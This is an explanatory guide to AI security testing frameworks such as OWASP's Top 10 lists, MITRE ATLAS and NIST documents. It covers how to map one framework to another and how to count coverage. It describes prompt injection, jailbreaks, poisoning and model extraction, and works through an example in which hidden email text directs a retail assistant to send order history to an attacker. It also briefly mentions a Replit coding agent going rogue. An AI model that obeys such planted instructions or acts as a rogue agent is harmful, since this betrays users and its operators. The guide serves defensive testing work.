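# Comparing AI security testing frameworks: crosswalks, coverage gaps and delays

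## The frameworks and what each is for

AI security testing is the practice of attacking an AI system to find out what a hostile person could make it do. Most of these systems are applications built around a large language model: chatbots, assistants that search a company's documents, coding tools, and agents, which are programs that let a model take actions such as sending email or running code. No tester can try everything, so organisations use published frameworks to choose what to test. "Framework" is a loose term that covers ranked lists, catalogues, standards and guides. An entry is the smallest numbered item in a framework, such as one risk or one technique. A crosswalk is a table that links the entries of one framework to those of another, and a coverage analysis counts how many attacks from a stated list a framework covers.

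Several frameworks often apply to one product because the people involved with it need different things. Suppose a retailer builds an assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and can issue refunds. Its developers want a short list of the mistakes that matter most. The red team, which the retailer hires to attack the assistant, wants a step-by-step catalogue of what attackers do. The compliance officer has to identify, for an auditor, who approved the release and who is responsible for a failure. A large customer may want a certificate before it signs a contract. No single framework meets all of these needs, and few are intended to.

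### The attacks

CrowdStrike's *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* defines prompt injection as an attack that uses instructions to manipulate a model into unwanted behaviour, such as leaking data or taking unauthorised actions. The injection is direct when the attacker types the instructions into the system, and indirect when the attacker plants them in a web page, email or document that the system later reads on someone else's behalf. These attacks work because a language model, unlike a database, does not separate commands from data. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved documents as one stream of text with no enforced trust boundary.

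A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to drop the safety rules its developer gave it. Not every prompt injection is a jailbreak, though people often use the terms as synonyms. For example, an email that makes the retailer's assistant refund the wrong customer is a prompt injection, but it doesn't make the underlying model break any safety rule.

Poisoning means corrupting training data, or the model itself, so that the finished system behaves as the attacker wants. The term is now also used for attacks that involve no training. For example, ATLAS, the catalogue of attack techniques that the US non-profit MITRE maintains, has an entry called AI agent context poisoning, which concerns an agent's memory and conversation threads. Model extraction means copying a private model through its public interface. According to older ATLAS text copied by MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat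 data, the attacker queries the model repeatedly and uses the answers as labels to train a second model that mimics the original. The attacker can then rehearse further attacks on the copy.

Resource exhaustion means sending inputs that make a system compute so much that it slows, stops or runs up a large bill. A side-channel attack recovers secrets from by-products of a system's operation, such as response times or the size of encrypted messages, rather than from the model's output. Supply-chain compromise means tampering with a component before the developer installs it, whether a downloaded model, a dataset, a software library or a connector to an outside tool.

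The frameworks sometimes use different names from these plain ones. MITRE (2026) calls resource exhaustion Denial of AI Service, while OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, covers it under Unbounded Consumption. The two categories are not equivalent, because OWASP's 2025 text for Unbounded Consumption also included model extraction by repeated querying.

### Ranked risk lists

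OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is probably the framework that a developer meets first. The 2026 edition is final. OWASP (2026) dates it 3 August 2026 on its own download page; Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives 4 August, and the press release from OWASP (2026) followed on 2 September. The ten entries, in the order that SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports, are:

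1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (the application has more tools or permissions than its task needs)
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure (an attacker reads back instructions or data that the application keeps from its users)
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the numerical index through which a system retrieves documents)
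10. Improper output handling (other software acts on the model's output without checking it)

The order reflects how dangerous each risk is judged to be more than how often it occurs. Infosecurity Magazine notes that prompt injection stays first despite relatively few recorded incidents. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted in OWASP's release, calls this the first edition to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data, and says the two agree most clearly on excessive agency. Because OWASP numbers entries by rank, a number identifies a risk only when given with the year. Number six was excessive agency in 2025 and is now unbounded consumption.

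In December 2025, OWASP released a separate list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario. Its entries are agent goal hijack (ASI01), tool misuse (ASI02), identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04), unexpected code execution (ASI05), memory and context poisoning (ASI06), insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07), cascading failures (ASI08), human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) and rogue agents (ASI10). Most entries include a known incident. The example for goal hijack is EchoLeak, in which a hidden prompt was used to steal data through an office assistant.

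OWASP ranks risks, which include more than attacks, so several entries on the two lists need no attacker. A model can misinform its users unprompted, an error can cascade through a chain of agents by accident, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate rogue agents with an episode in which a coding agent from the company Replit went wrong by itself. Anyone who uses these lists to count attacks first has to decide how to treat these entries.

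### Technique catalogues and taxonomies

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) follows the pattern of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders break into ordinary computer networks. It lists attackers' goals as tactics and the means of achieving them as techniques. The newest data file found, release 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), defines 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to ATT&CK tactics, such as reconnaissance and exfiltration. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, have no counterpart there. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* explains that these two matter because an attacker who can only query a public interface has far fewer options than one who holds the model's weights, and because much of the preparation, such as training a proxy model, happens offline.

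Each technique has an identifier, a description, the platforms it applies to (predictive, generative or agentic AI, or the enterprise around them) and a maturity level. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced the maturity level to record the evidence behind a technique. Feasible means that researchers have made it work, Demonstrated means that a red team or similar exercise has shown it on a realistic system, and Realized means that a real attacker has used it. Prompt injection is AML.T0051. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection attacks, lists its three sub-techniques: direct, indirect, and triggered, where an event in the victim's environment activates the injected instructions.

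The size of ATLAS depends on whether sub-techniques are counted. CyberDefenders puts the 2026.05 release at roughly 101 techniques, or about 170 with sub-techniques. EC-Council, a training company, reports 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. The same tests can therefore produce quite different coverage figures, depending on which total is used. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has also moved to monthly releases, so it helps to record the release as well as the count. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists AI-focused techniques among the October 2026 additions to ATT&CK, so ATLAS does not contain every AI technique that MITRE publishes.

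NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is meant to provide a common vocabulary so that, for example, two standards bodies mean the same thing by "model extraction". It sorts attacks by their properties, whereas ATLAS is arranged around the course of an operation. HS Today's *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations* lists the properties as the type of system, the phase of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

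The latest final edition is E2025, from March 2025. A draft successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), came out on 9 November under a new number, SP 2400-102, and is open for comment until 18 December 2026. The draft uses "SI systems" where E2025 used "AI". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the change to an executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A keyword search for "AI" can therefore miss new NIST documents on the same subject.

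### Governance standards, test guides and vendor frameworks

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) divides the management of AI risk into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and lists outcomes that an organisation should reach under each. The companion Generative AI Profile adds suggested actions for systems that generate text, images or code. NIST is also working on a Cyber AI Profile. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, it applies the structure of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI and gives each outcome a priority from 1 to 3. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international management-system standard. It sets requirements for how an organisation assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks, keeps records and reviews itself, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets them.

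Test guides are for the people who run the tests. OWASP has an AI Testing Guide, which lists individual tests, and a GenAI Red Teaming Guide, which covers planning and running an attack exercise. Commercial laboratories also write their own test methods. In an April press release, NSS Labs (2026) describes a method with eight dimensions, including prompt injection resistance and the security of agents' tool calls, and hundreds of thousands of attack variations that vendors do not fully see in advance. The method tests products that companies place around their AI to protect it, and covers only the features that each vendor publicly documents. It does not test the application behind the product, so a good result applies only to the product.

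Vendor frameworks range from posters to full engineering guides. CrowdStrike's taxonomy lists more than 185 named techniques for prompt injection alone, more than ATLAS contains in total by either count. Sotiropoulos and colleagues mention that Microsoft's work on how agents fail and NVIDIA's framework for agentic systems both refer to OWASP's earlier guides. When a vendor framework and an OWASP list agree, it may be because both draw on the same earlier OWASP guides.

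| Framework and publisher | Edition | Entry | Intended reader | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for LLM Applications, OWASP | 2026 (3 August 2026) | Risk | Developers, architects, security teams | Excessive agency |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications, OWASP | December 2025 | Risk | Builders and defenders of agents | ASI06, memory and context poisoning |
| ATLAS, MITRE | 2026.07 | Technique or sub-technique | Defenders and red teams | AML.T0051, prompt injection |
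| AI 100-2, NIST | E2025 (March 2025) | Attack class | Authors of standards and guides | Model extraction |
| AI RMF, NIST | 1.0 (January 2023) | Outcome | Organisations that build or use AI | MEASURE 2.7, on evaluating security and resilience |
| Generative AI Profile, NIST | AI 600-1 (July 2024) | Suggested action | The same, for generative systems | Red-team the system against prompt injection and other attacks |
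| ISO/IEC 42001, ISO and IEC | 2023 | Requirement or control | Management and auditors | A.6.2.4, verification and validation |
| AI Testing Guide, OWASP | Version 1 (November 2025) | Test | Testers | AITG-APP-02, indirect prompt injection |
| Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods, CrowdStrike | Undated | Technique | Security teams | Techniques for indirect injection |

### Named, controlled, tested

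"This framework covers prompt injection" can mean three things. A framework names an attack if it mentions the attack, controls it if it prescribes a safeguard, and tests it if it gives a test procedure with a pass criterion. The retailer's assistant shows how much these differ. Suppose an attacker emails the shop a message containing a line of white text on a white background that tells the assistant to forward the customer's order history to an outside address.

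MITRE ATLAS lists indirect prompt injection as a sub-technique of AML.T0051. A red team can learn from the entry that the attack exists and how it fits with an attacker's other techniques, which is enough to add it to a list of attacks to try.

The 2025 text of OWASP's entry on prompt injection recommended, among other measures, that developers mark outside content as untrusted, give the application the fewest privileges it can work with, and require human approval for high-risk actions. For the retailer, limiting privileges might mean that the assistant can send mail only to the address on the order. The entry also recommended adversarial testing, but it gave no procedure and didn't state what result counts as failure, so the attack remains at the controlled level.

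At the tested level, someone can run the procedure and get a pass or fail result. The retailer's testers could plant the hidden line in fifty emails, ask the assistant to summarise each one, log every message it tries to send, and fail the product if any message goes to the attacker's address. (Fifty is only an illustration; the right number depends on how much the model's behaviour varies.) OWASP's AI Testing Guide has an entry for indirect prompt injection that a team can adapt in this way. MITRE is moving in the same direction. Cunningham and Dotter describe playbooks, with code, for emulating prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and MITRE plans to release them publicly. A playbook supplies the steps of an attack, and it reaches the tested level once it also defines which outcome fails the system.

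Entries at different levels do not always match up. A least-privilege rule limits the damage from indirect prompt injection even if the document that contains it never mentions the attack, and a general requirement to verify a system before release could be read as covering almost any attack or none. Anyone building a crosswalk has to decide whether to count such general controls as coverage. The decision affects governance standards most, because they consist largely of these controls.

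ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF set out who assesses the risks, who accepts them and who checks the work. They were never meant to list attacks, so leaving one out is not automatically a defect. Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) describes the draft Cyber AI Profile as a set of recommended considerations rather than particular requirements, and Mondaq adds that it does not replace existing security frameworks. A list of attacks would also be impractical in an international standard, which takes years to revise. The list would be out of date for most of the standard's life, whereas a duty to assess current risks also covers attacks invented later.

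The argument excuses the omission, but a certificate still cannot serve as a test result. An auditor can confirm that the retailer has a documented process for verification and validation even if nobody has ever sent the assistant a hostile email. The argument is weaker for the Generative AI Profile, which names prompt injection, data poisoning and model extraction in its suggested actions, so a reviewer can reasonably ask why it omits other attacks. For ISO/IEC 42001, it is fairer to ask whether the retailer, in meeting the standard, has made a particular person responsible for finding out about new attacks and getting them tested.

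## How to map one framework to another and count the overlap

A crosswalk usually takes the form of a spreadsheet with two columns of identifiers. Its reliability depends on decisions that the columns do not show, such as which editions the mapper read and what a link between two entries means. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, set out NIST's official method for making and recording these decisions. NIST wrote it for documents on cybersecurity and privacy, but it works for other material too. With a check on agreement and a count added at the end, the procedure has seven steps:

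1. Fix the versions of both frameworks.
2. Choose the unit, meaning the level of detail at which to compare entries.
3. Choose the direction, meaning whose entries to start from.
4. State the relationship for each pair of entries.
5. Record the reason for each relationship.
6. Have a second person code a sample independently.
7. Count.

Before starting, the mapper should write one sentence about who will use the crosswalk and why. For the retailer's assistant, the sentence might be "The red team needs to know which ATLAS techniques to try for each OWASP risk." Scarfone and colleagues warn that people who receive a mapping without such a statement have to guess what it means.

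### Versions, unit and direction

Both frameworks in the retailer's crosswalk keep changing, so the crosswalk should give the year of the OWASP list and the number of the ATLAS release. The names of entries can change too. Palo Alto Networks' *Potential denial of wallet abusing AI services*, the documentation for a security alert, calls AML.T0029 "Denial of ML Service", although MITRE now uses "Denial of AI Service". The identifier is the same, so matching entries by identifier is safer, with the names kept for readers.

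The crosswalk also needs its own version number. NIST's *National OLIR Program* (2024), the submission guide for its public catalogue of mappings, calls for the version and date of the document, the name of the mapping's creator, and whether the mapping includes every entry. A revision gets a new major number if people who rely on the mapping may have to change something, and a new minor number if it only adds links.

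The amount of work depends largely on the unit being mapped. Ten OWASP entries and roughly 101 ATLAS techniques make about 1,010 pairs, and including sub-techniques raises the total to about 1,700. Scarfone and colleagues advise against mapping at the lowest level just because it exists. They also recommend recording only the strongest direct relationships, since a crosswalk full of tenuous links is of little use. A red team can reasonably compromise by mapping techniques, and using sub-techniques only where one technique contains attacks that need different tests.

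The red team's question depends on which framework it starts from. It can start from OWASP and ask which techniques to try for each risk, or start from ATLAS and ask which risk each technique belongs to. Some ATLAS techniques, such as reading a company's technical blogs for clues, may not belong to any risk. Scarfone and colleagues say that checking even a one-way mapping in the other direction can reveal relationships the mapper missed.

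### Relationship types

The simplest link records only that two entries are related. NIST uses the term "concept crosswalk" only for a table of such links. This kind of table is suitable for a first draft or a list of further reading. Measuring overlap requires more detail, so NIST's method uses five relationship types from set theory, which the examples below apply to AI frameworks.

| Relationship of A to B | Meaning | Example (A, then B) |
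|---|---|---|
| Equal | A and B have the same content | ATLAS AML.T0051.001 and OWASP test AITG-APP-02, both on indirect prompt injection |
| Subset | B contains all of A and more | ATLAS AML.T0051.001 and OWASP's prompt injection risk |
| Superset | A contains all of B and more | OWASP's prompt injection risk and ATLAS AML.T0051.001 |
| Overlap ("intersects with" in NIST's wording) | A and B share some content, and each has content that the other lacks | OWASP 2025 LLM10 and ATLAS AML.T0024 |
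| None | A and B share nothing | OWASP's misinformation risk and ATLAS AML.T0034, cost harvesting |

The mapper must also say what kind of similarity the relationship describes. NIST allows three rationales: syntactic (the wording), semantic (the meaning) and functional (the result of carrying the entries out). Scarfone and colleagues illustrate the difference with two NIST requirements on managing identities and credentials. The two overlap syntactically, because one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals" and a few words are in a different order. They are semantically equal if "users" and "individuals" mean the same in their respective documents. The relationship in the first row of the table also depends on the rationale, because the ATLAS entry and the OWASP test concern the same attack, but only the test gives a tester something to run.

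Set theory works well for comparing entries of the same kind. When one entry helps to meet a requirement in the other framework, NIST offers the relationship "supports", which the mapper can qualify as an example, an integral part or a prerequisite. Red-teaming a system against prompt injection, for instance, supports the AI RMF outcome on evaluating security and resilience, as one example of how to achieve it. Neither scheme works well for pairing an attack with a safeguard. A least-privilege rule, for example, is not part of an injection attack and does not help to achieve it. Scarfone and colleagues say that their predefined styles do not cover every case, and they allow custom ones. A team that maps attacks to controls can add a relationship type called "mitigates" and a column recording whether the framework names, controls or tests the attack.

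One sentence is enough to justify each relationship, but it should identify what the two entries share and what each adds. "Both concern availability" is too vague to check. The justification is most useful for overlaps, because readers can't tell from the label alone which part the two entries share.

### A worked row: Unbounded Consumption

One row often needs several links. For example, Unbounded Consumption, LLM10 in OWASP's 2025 list, covers overloading a service, running up its bill and copying a model by repeated querying. Most published links refer to the 2025 edition. The table compares meanings and covers only applications built on language models.

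| ATLAS entry | What the attacker does | LLM10 is a... | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0029, Denial of AI Service | Overloads the system so that others cannot use it | Superset | LLM10 adds cost and model copying |
| AML.T0034, Cost Harvesting | Drives up the victim's bill | Superset | LLM10 adds model copying |
| AML.T0024, exfiltration through the inference API | Extracts private information through the model's normal interface | Partial overlap | Both cover model copying; LLM10 adds overload and cost, AML.T0024 adds the recovery of training data |
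| AML.T0024.002, Extract AI Model | Copies the model through its interface | Superset | LLM10 adds overload and cost |

If the team included image classifiers, all three "superset" rows would change to "overlap", because ATLAS also applies to systems without a language model, which OWASP's list leaves out.

The first two techniques differ in the attacker's purpose. MITRE D3FEND's *Cost Harvesting*, a page in MITRE's catalogue of defences that reproduces the ATLAS definition, describes an attempt to cause financial harm but adds that the service may become unavailable as a result. If the retailer's testers flood the assistant with requests until it slows down and the bill rises, they have tried both techniques with one test, which would add two to a count of techniques.

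Cost Harvesting has three sub-techniques. MITRE D3FEND's *Excessive Queries* describes a flood of ordinary requests. MITRE D3FEND's *Resource-Intensive Queries* describes fewer but expensive ones, such as prompts that demand extremely long answers, which may be harder to detect. MITRE D3FEND's *Agentic Resource Consumption* describes an attacker getting an agent to waste money on needless tool calls, which may involve prompt injection, for example an instruction to summarise a text 1,000 times. This third sub-technique therefore overlaps with OWASP's prompt injection risk as well as with LLM10, a connection that a crosswalk at technique level would miss. It is also the one that needs a separate test, because a limit on the number of customer emails would not stop a single email from triggering a thousand lookups.

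Published mappings of LLM10 include fewer techniques than the table. Palo Alto Networks and 0din's *Security boundary*, which sets out what an AI bug-bounty programme accepts, both link it only to AML.T0029 and AML.T0034. These narrower mappings make sense in context, because the Palo Alto Networks alert responds to a sudden spike in requests and 0din describes Unbounded Consumption purely as exhausting resources. But a red team that treated either mapping as complete would not try to copy the model.

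### Why links cannot be chained

AML.T0024 also overlaps with LLM02, Sensitive Information Disclosure, because an attacker can use the same interface to recover private training data. A program that joins tables by ATLAS identifier would link LLM10 to LLM02 through AML.T0024 and report a match, even though the two OWASP risks call for different tests and defences. A cap on requests makes a model harder to copy, but it does little to stop a single question from getting the retailer's assistant to reveal another customer's address.

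The error arises because LLM10 overlaps with one part of AML.T0024 and LLM02 overlaps with another. In general, if A overlaps with B and B overlaps with C, that doesn't show whether A overlaps with C. Some chains are sound, such as when A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, which makes A a subset of C. But a subset link followed by a superset link doesn't establish how A and C are related. For example, direct and indirect prompt injection are both subsets of prompt injection, and neither contains the other. If a table lists links without their types, a program cannot tell which chains are sound.

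*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) maps OWASP's 2025 list to CWE, MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses. It links both Sensitive Information Disclosure and System Prompt Leakage to CWE-200, the exposure of sensitive information, and explains that one weakness can appear in different attack scenarios. Both links are correct, but the two risks aren't equivalent, because a chatbot can leak a customer's address without revealing any of its system prompt.

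The Palo Alto Networks alert could mislead in the same way. It lists AML.T0034 alongside Resource Hijacking, an ATT&CK technique, presumably because either could cause a spike in requests. But the ATLAS definition distinguishes cost harvesting, which aims to make the victim pay, from resource hijacking, in which the attacker uses the victim's computing power for their own purposes.

### Pairwise mapping or a hub

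Mapping every framework directly to every other quickly becomes impractical, because n frameworks need n(n − 1)/2 crosswalks. For 25 frameworks, that is 300. Mapping each framework once to a common document, called a hub, takes only 25 crosswalks, or 24 if one of the frameworks serves as the hub. A separate hub also makes updates easier. When MITRE publishes a new ATLAS release, only one crosswalk needs rechecking, compared with 24 in the pairwise scheme.

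The drawback of a hub is that every comparison depends on more than one mapping. *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024) describes NIST's catalogue, where one document in each mapping must be a NIST publication, which can then serve as a hub for the others. A reporting tool finds entries in two documents that link to the same NIST entry. NIST calls the results derived relationship mappings and says they are "not considered verified nor authoritative". Even where both links are "equal", meeting one requirement does not guarantee compliance with the other.

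Derived links are still a useful starting point. In one example from Keller and colleagues, an analyst wants to compare requirement 3.4.1 of NIST's SP 800-171 with the Cybersecurity Framework. The requirement links to control CM-8 in a third NIST document, SP 800-53, and CM-8 links to four entries in the Cybersecurity Framework. The analyst still has to read those four entries, but can start with them instead of reading the entire framework.

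A hub also loses any risk it has no entry for. Singh and colleagues found no CWE equivalent for misinformation, so with CWE as the hub, that risk would appear to match nothing in any other framework. Their mapping of LLM10 to CWE covers resource exhaustion but not model copying. A hub for AI attacks therefore needs to be at least as detailed as the frameworks attached to it. A direct mapping is worth the extra work for the few pairs that a certificate or release decision depends on.

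### Asserted and inferred links

A link usually deserves more trust if it comes from the publisher of one of the frameworks, who knows what the entry was supposed to include. NIST's catalogue records whether the document's owner produced the mapping, and Keller and colleagues advise readers to prefer mappings that the owner did produce. They also separate "bilateral" mappings, which NIST made or checked, from "unilateral" ones, which NIST has not validated. A listing in the catalogue therefore doesn't mean that NIST has validated the mapping. For example, P-SSCRM (2026), a framework for managing software supply-chain risk, announced in February that the programme had accepted its crosswalk to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. The mapping is unilateral because P-SSCRM is not a NIST document, so NIST screened the submission but did not validate each link.

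*A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of a crosswalk can rest on inference. It collects 1,214 records of techniques used by 44 attacker groups, malware families and campaigns known to target healthcare, covering 333 different ATT&CK techniques. It then uses ATLAS to assess which of these techniques also threaten AI systems in hospitals.

MITRE publishes 33 cross-references from ATLAS to ATT&CK. Rahi and colleagues matched the remaining techniques by tactic and labelled those matches as inferences. They do not report how many of the 33 fall among their 333 techniques, so at most about 10% have a published link. Of their 23 high-priority techniques, six have a published link and 17 rely on inference. These inferences are weak evidence for a tester, because a shared tactic means only that two techniques serve the same goal. Looking up a computer's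 network settings and getting a chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions are both forms of discovery, but testing for one does not show whether a system is vulnerable to the other.

Each ATLAS cross-reference to ATT&CK consists of an identifier and a web address, with no relationship type or reason, which makes it a bare link in NIST's terms. The data therefore don't support Rahi and colleagues' reading of each cross-reference as an assertion that the ATT&CK technique causes harm in an AI setting without modification. For example, the ATLAS entry for phishing discusses deepfakes and chatbots that get people to reveal passwords, so MITRE has clearly adapted the ATT&CK technique cited there.

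Mappings can also differ in their level of detail. In the 2026.07 release, the ATLAS entry for command and scripting interpreters links to T1059, the general ATT&CK technique. Rahi and colleagues, who used version 5.5.0, mark T1059.001, the sub-technique for PowerShell, as having a direct link from MITRE. The data may have changed between releases, or they may have extended the link from the general technique to the sub-technique. Recording the source, release and exact identifier for each link in a crosswalk would show which explanation is right.

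### Checking agreement with a second coder

Two careful people can map the same pair differently. Scarfone and colleagues recommend having other experts review a representative sample early to reduce individual bias and inconsistency, but they don't specify a measure of agreement. Having a second person do the mapping independently is a stricter check than review, because a reviewer who sees the first answer tends to accept it. The second person should receive the frameworks and the written rules, but not the first person's links.

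Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of pairs on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each had assigned the same number of links at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two people at the retailer judge the same 50 pairs:

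| | Second coder: link | Second coder: no link | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: link | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| First coder: no link | 4 | 28 | 32 |
| Total | 16 | 34 | 50 |

The two coders agree on 12 + 28 = 40 of the 50 pairs, so pₒ = 0.80. By chance, both would choose "link" with probability 18/50 × 16/50 = 0.115, and both would choose "no link" with probability 32/50 × 34/50 = 0.435. The sum gives pₑ = 0.55, so κ = (0.80 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 0.56. This means that 80% agreement is only slightly more than halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

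Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters because most pairs in a crosswalk have no link. For example, a list of ten risks and a standard with 95 controls make 950 pairs. If two coders each find 15 links and have none in common, they still agree on the 920 pairs that both left empty. Their raw agreement is 97%, but kappa is slightly below zero.

The same imbalance affects sampling, because a random sample of 50 from those 950 pairs would contain, on average, fewer than one of the first coder's links. A better sample draws some pairs from those the first coder linked and some from the rest. This mix affects kappa, so kappa should be reported with the table of counts. The same formula applies to all five relationship types, and a weighted version can penalise confusing "subset" with "overlap" less than confusing "equal" with "none".

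Kappa has no universal pass mark. The ten disagreements in the example are probably more informative than the kappa of 0.56. If most of them involve general controls, such as a duty to verify a system before release, the team has not settled whether such controls count as coverage. The team should write a rule, then test it on a new sample.

### Counting, and why direction changes the result

The simplest coverage figure is the share of entries in the starting framework that have at least one link to the other framework. Reversing the direction changes both the number of linked entries and the total. Two automated crosswalks from TheArtOfService, a company that sells compliance tools, illustrate this. The company describes them as AI-assisted interpretations, and they serve here only as examples, not as authorities on either framework. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025 vs ISO 27001:2022*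 reports 62% coverage, while *ISO 27001:2022 vs OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* reports 9%.

ISO 27001 is a general standard for information security. The first figure is the share of the OWASP list that has some counterpart in the standard. The second is the share of the standard's controls that have some counterpart in the OWASP list, which would be low even for an excellent mapping because much of the standard doesn't deal specifically with language models.

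Direction is not the only difference. The first page counts eight units on the OWASP side. Five of them have links, and those five combine nine of the ten OWASP entries. That leaves only data and model poisoning for the other three units, whose contents the page does not list. The second page keeps the original ten entries. The underlying links are the same 15 on both pages, apart from two duplicate rows on the first and the effects of the merging. Those 15 links can produce four different percentages:

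| Starting from | Unit | Linked | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP 2025 | Units, as counted on the first page | 5 | 8 | 62% |
| OWASP 2025 | Original entries | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| ISO 27001 | Controls, as counted on the second page | 9 | 95 | 9% |
| ISO 27001 | Controls, as counted on the first page | 9 | 106 | 8% |

Merging also hides gaps. TheArtOfService combines prompt injection with system prompt leakage and counts the unit as covered, but on the second page all of the unit's links belong to system prompt leakage and none to prompt injection. Unbounded consumption likewise counts as covered because it shares a unit with excessive agency. The first page also gives two different gap counts, zero at the top and three further down.

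Partial links create a similar problem in crosswalks made by hand. If a framework covers denial of service but not model copying, a simple count still includes LLM10 as fully covered. The retailer can avoid this by reporting fully and partly covered entries separately, but only if the mapper recorded the relationship types. It also helps to enter "none" for every pair that someone examined and rejected. Otherwise an empty cell could mean either that the entries are unrelated or that nobody compared them.

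## Choosing and checking a published crosswalk

Mapping two frameworks properly takes a long time, so most teams will look for a published crosswalk. These serve different purposes. OWASP links AI risks to the controls in general security standards, two academics have compared recorded attacks with a risk list, and vendors such as Cisco compare existing frameworks before presenting their own. The retailer has to find a crosswalk that links the documents it uses, then check how carefully those links were made.

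### OWASP's industry crosswalk

The broadest of these is OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), published on 1 September. It maps 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST and ISO publications, ATLAS and the EU AI Act. OWASP offers it to organisations that want to know which controls address which AI risks, and where their own controls leave gaps.

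OWASP's announcement page does not name the four lists, but three of them are probably those covered by an earlier version, the *GenAI Security Crosswalk* software package from April 2026. That version covered the ten LLM risks in OWASP's 2025 edition, the ten agentic risks, and 21 data security risks from a separate list. These total 41 entries, so the fourth list probably has ten. It could be OWASP's Top 10 for non-human identities, which are the accounts and keys that software uses to log in to other software. It could also be the 2026 LLM list, if OWASP now counts it separately from the 2025 edition. The September page mentions only LLM, agentic and data security risks, which fits the 2026 LLM list slightly better.

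Emmanuel Guilherme Junior, who leads OWASP's data security initiative, created and runs the crosswalk. According to the April documentation, every file lists the controls in a given framework that address a given vulnerability. That description fits the files for ISO standards well, but several others contain something different. The ATLAS files list attack techniques, so they stay at the named level. The files for MAESTRO, a threat-modelling method from the Cloud Security Alliance, assign each risk to the layer of the system where it begins. The files for OWASP's AI Testing Guide reach the tested level, with 50 test cases for the agentic list alone, each with a pass criterion. The retailer's red team would therefore find the ATLAS and AI Testing Guide files more useful than the rest.

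The links also vary in how specific they are. OWASP describes the ATLAS files as mapping individual techniques, in some cases with real incidents or complete attack chains, which a tester can act on. The AI RMF file for the LLM list gives something under Govern, Map, Measure and Manage for every vulnerability, but these functions are broad enough to fit almost any risk. For agents, the AI RMF file ties its policy on autonomy to GOVERN 1.7, which covers taking AI systems out of service safely. That is only a small part of deciding how much an agent may do alone. The ISO/IEC 42001 file for agents cites control A.5.2, on impact assessment, for all ten entries. An impact assessment may be useful for each of them, but citing the same control for every risk doesn't show the retailer how to treat memory poisoning differently from rogue agents. These files may also contain narrower links, which are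 worth looking for.

The April package also shows how hard it is to keep a crosswalk of this size consistent. Its short description gave 17 frameworks, its introduction and main matrix gave 20, and its table of source lists gave 23. The mapping files cover 24 different targets, because one appears only with the LLM list and another only with the agentic list. The project probably grew faster than its documentation. Another part of the same page listed 13 test profiles for Garak and six for PyRIT, two open-source tools for attacking language models, while the directory listing showed seven and three. These mismatches don't make any particular link wrong, but they do suggest that nobody rereads everything when something changes. The September version has more to reread, with 51 × 25 = 1,275 pairs of vulnerability and framework, and a new edition of one ten-item list affects 250 of them.

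Most of the validation that OWASP describes is automatic. One script checks the files for missing sections, broken links and wrong counts, although it evidently missed an error in the number of frameworks. Another checks weekly for changes to the source lists and target frameworks, and opens a task when it finds one. Software can detect a new version of MITRE ATLAS, but a person has to decide whether the existing mapping is still correct. None of these checks compares the judgements of two people who mapped the same pair independently.

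The package came with a web application that scores an organisation's coverage "in 60 seconds" from a list of the frameworks it implements. At the lowest tier, the score depends entirely on boxes the user ticks. The highest tier, "Tool-Validated", requires evidence for only 20 of the 41 entries. Acceptable evidence includes the output of attack tools, but also compliance reports, and the package generates such reports from its own mapping data. The retailer could use the score to plan its work, but should not show it to a customer as a test result.

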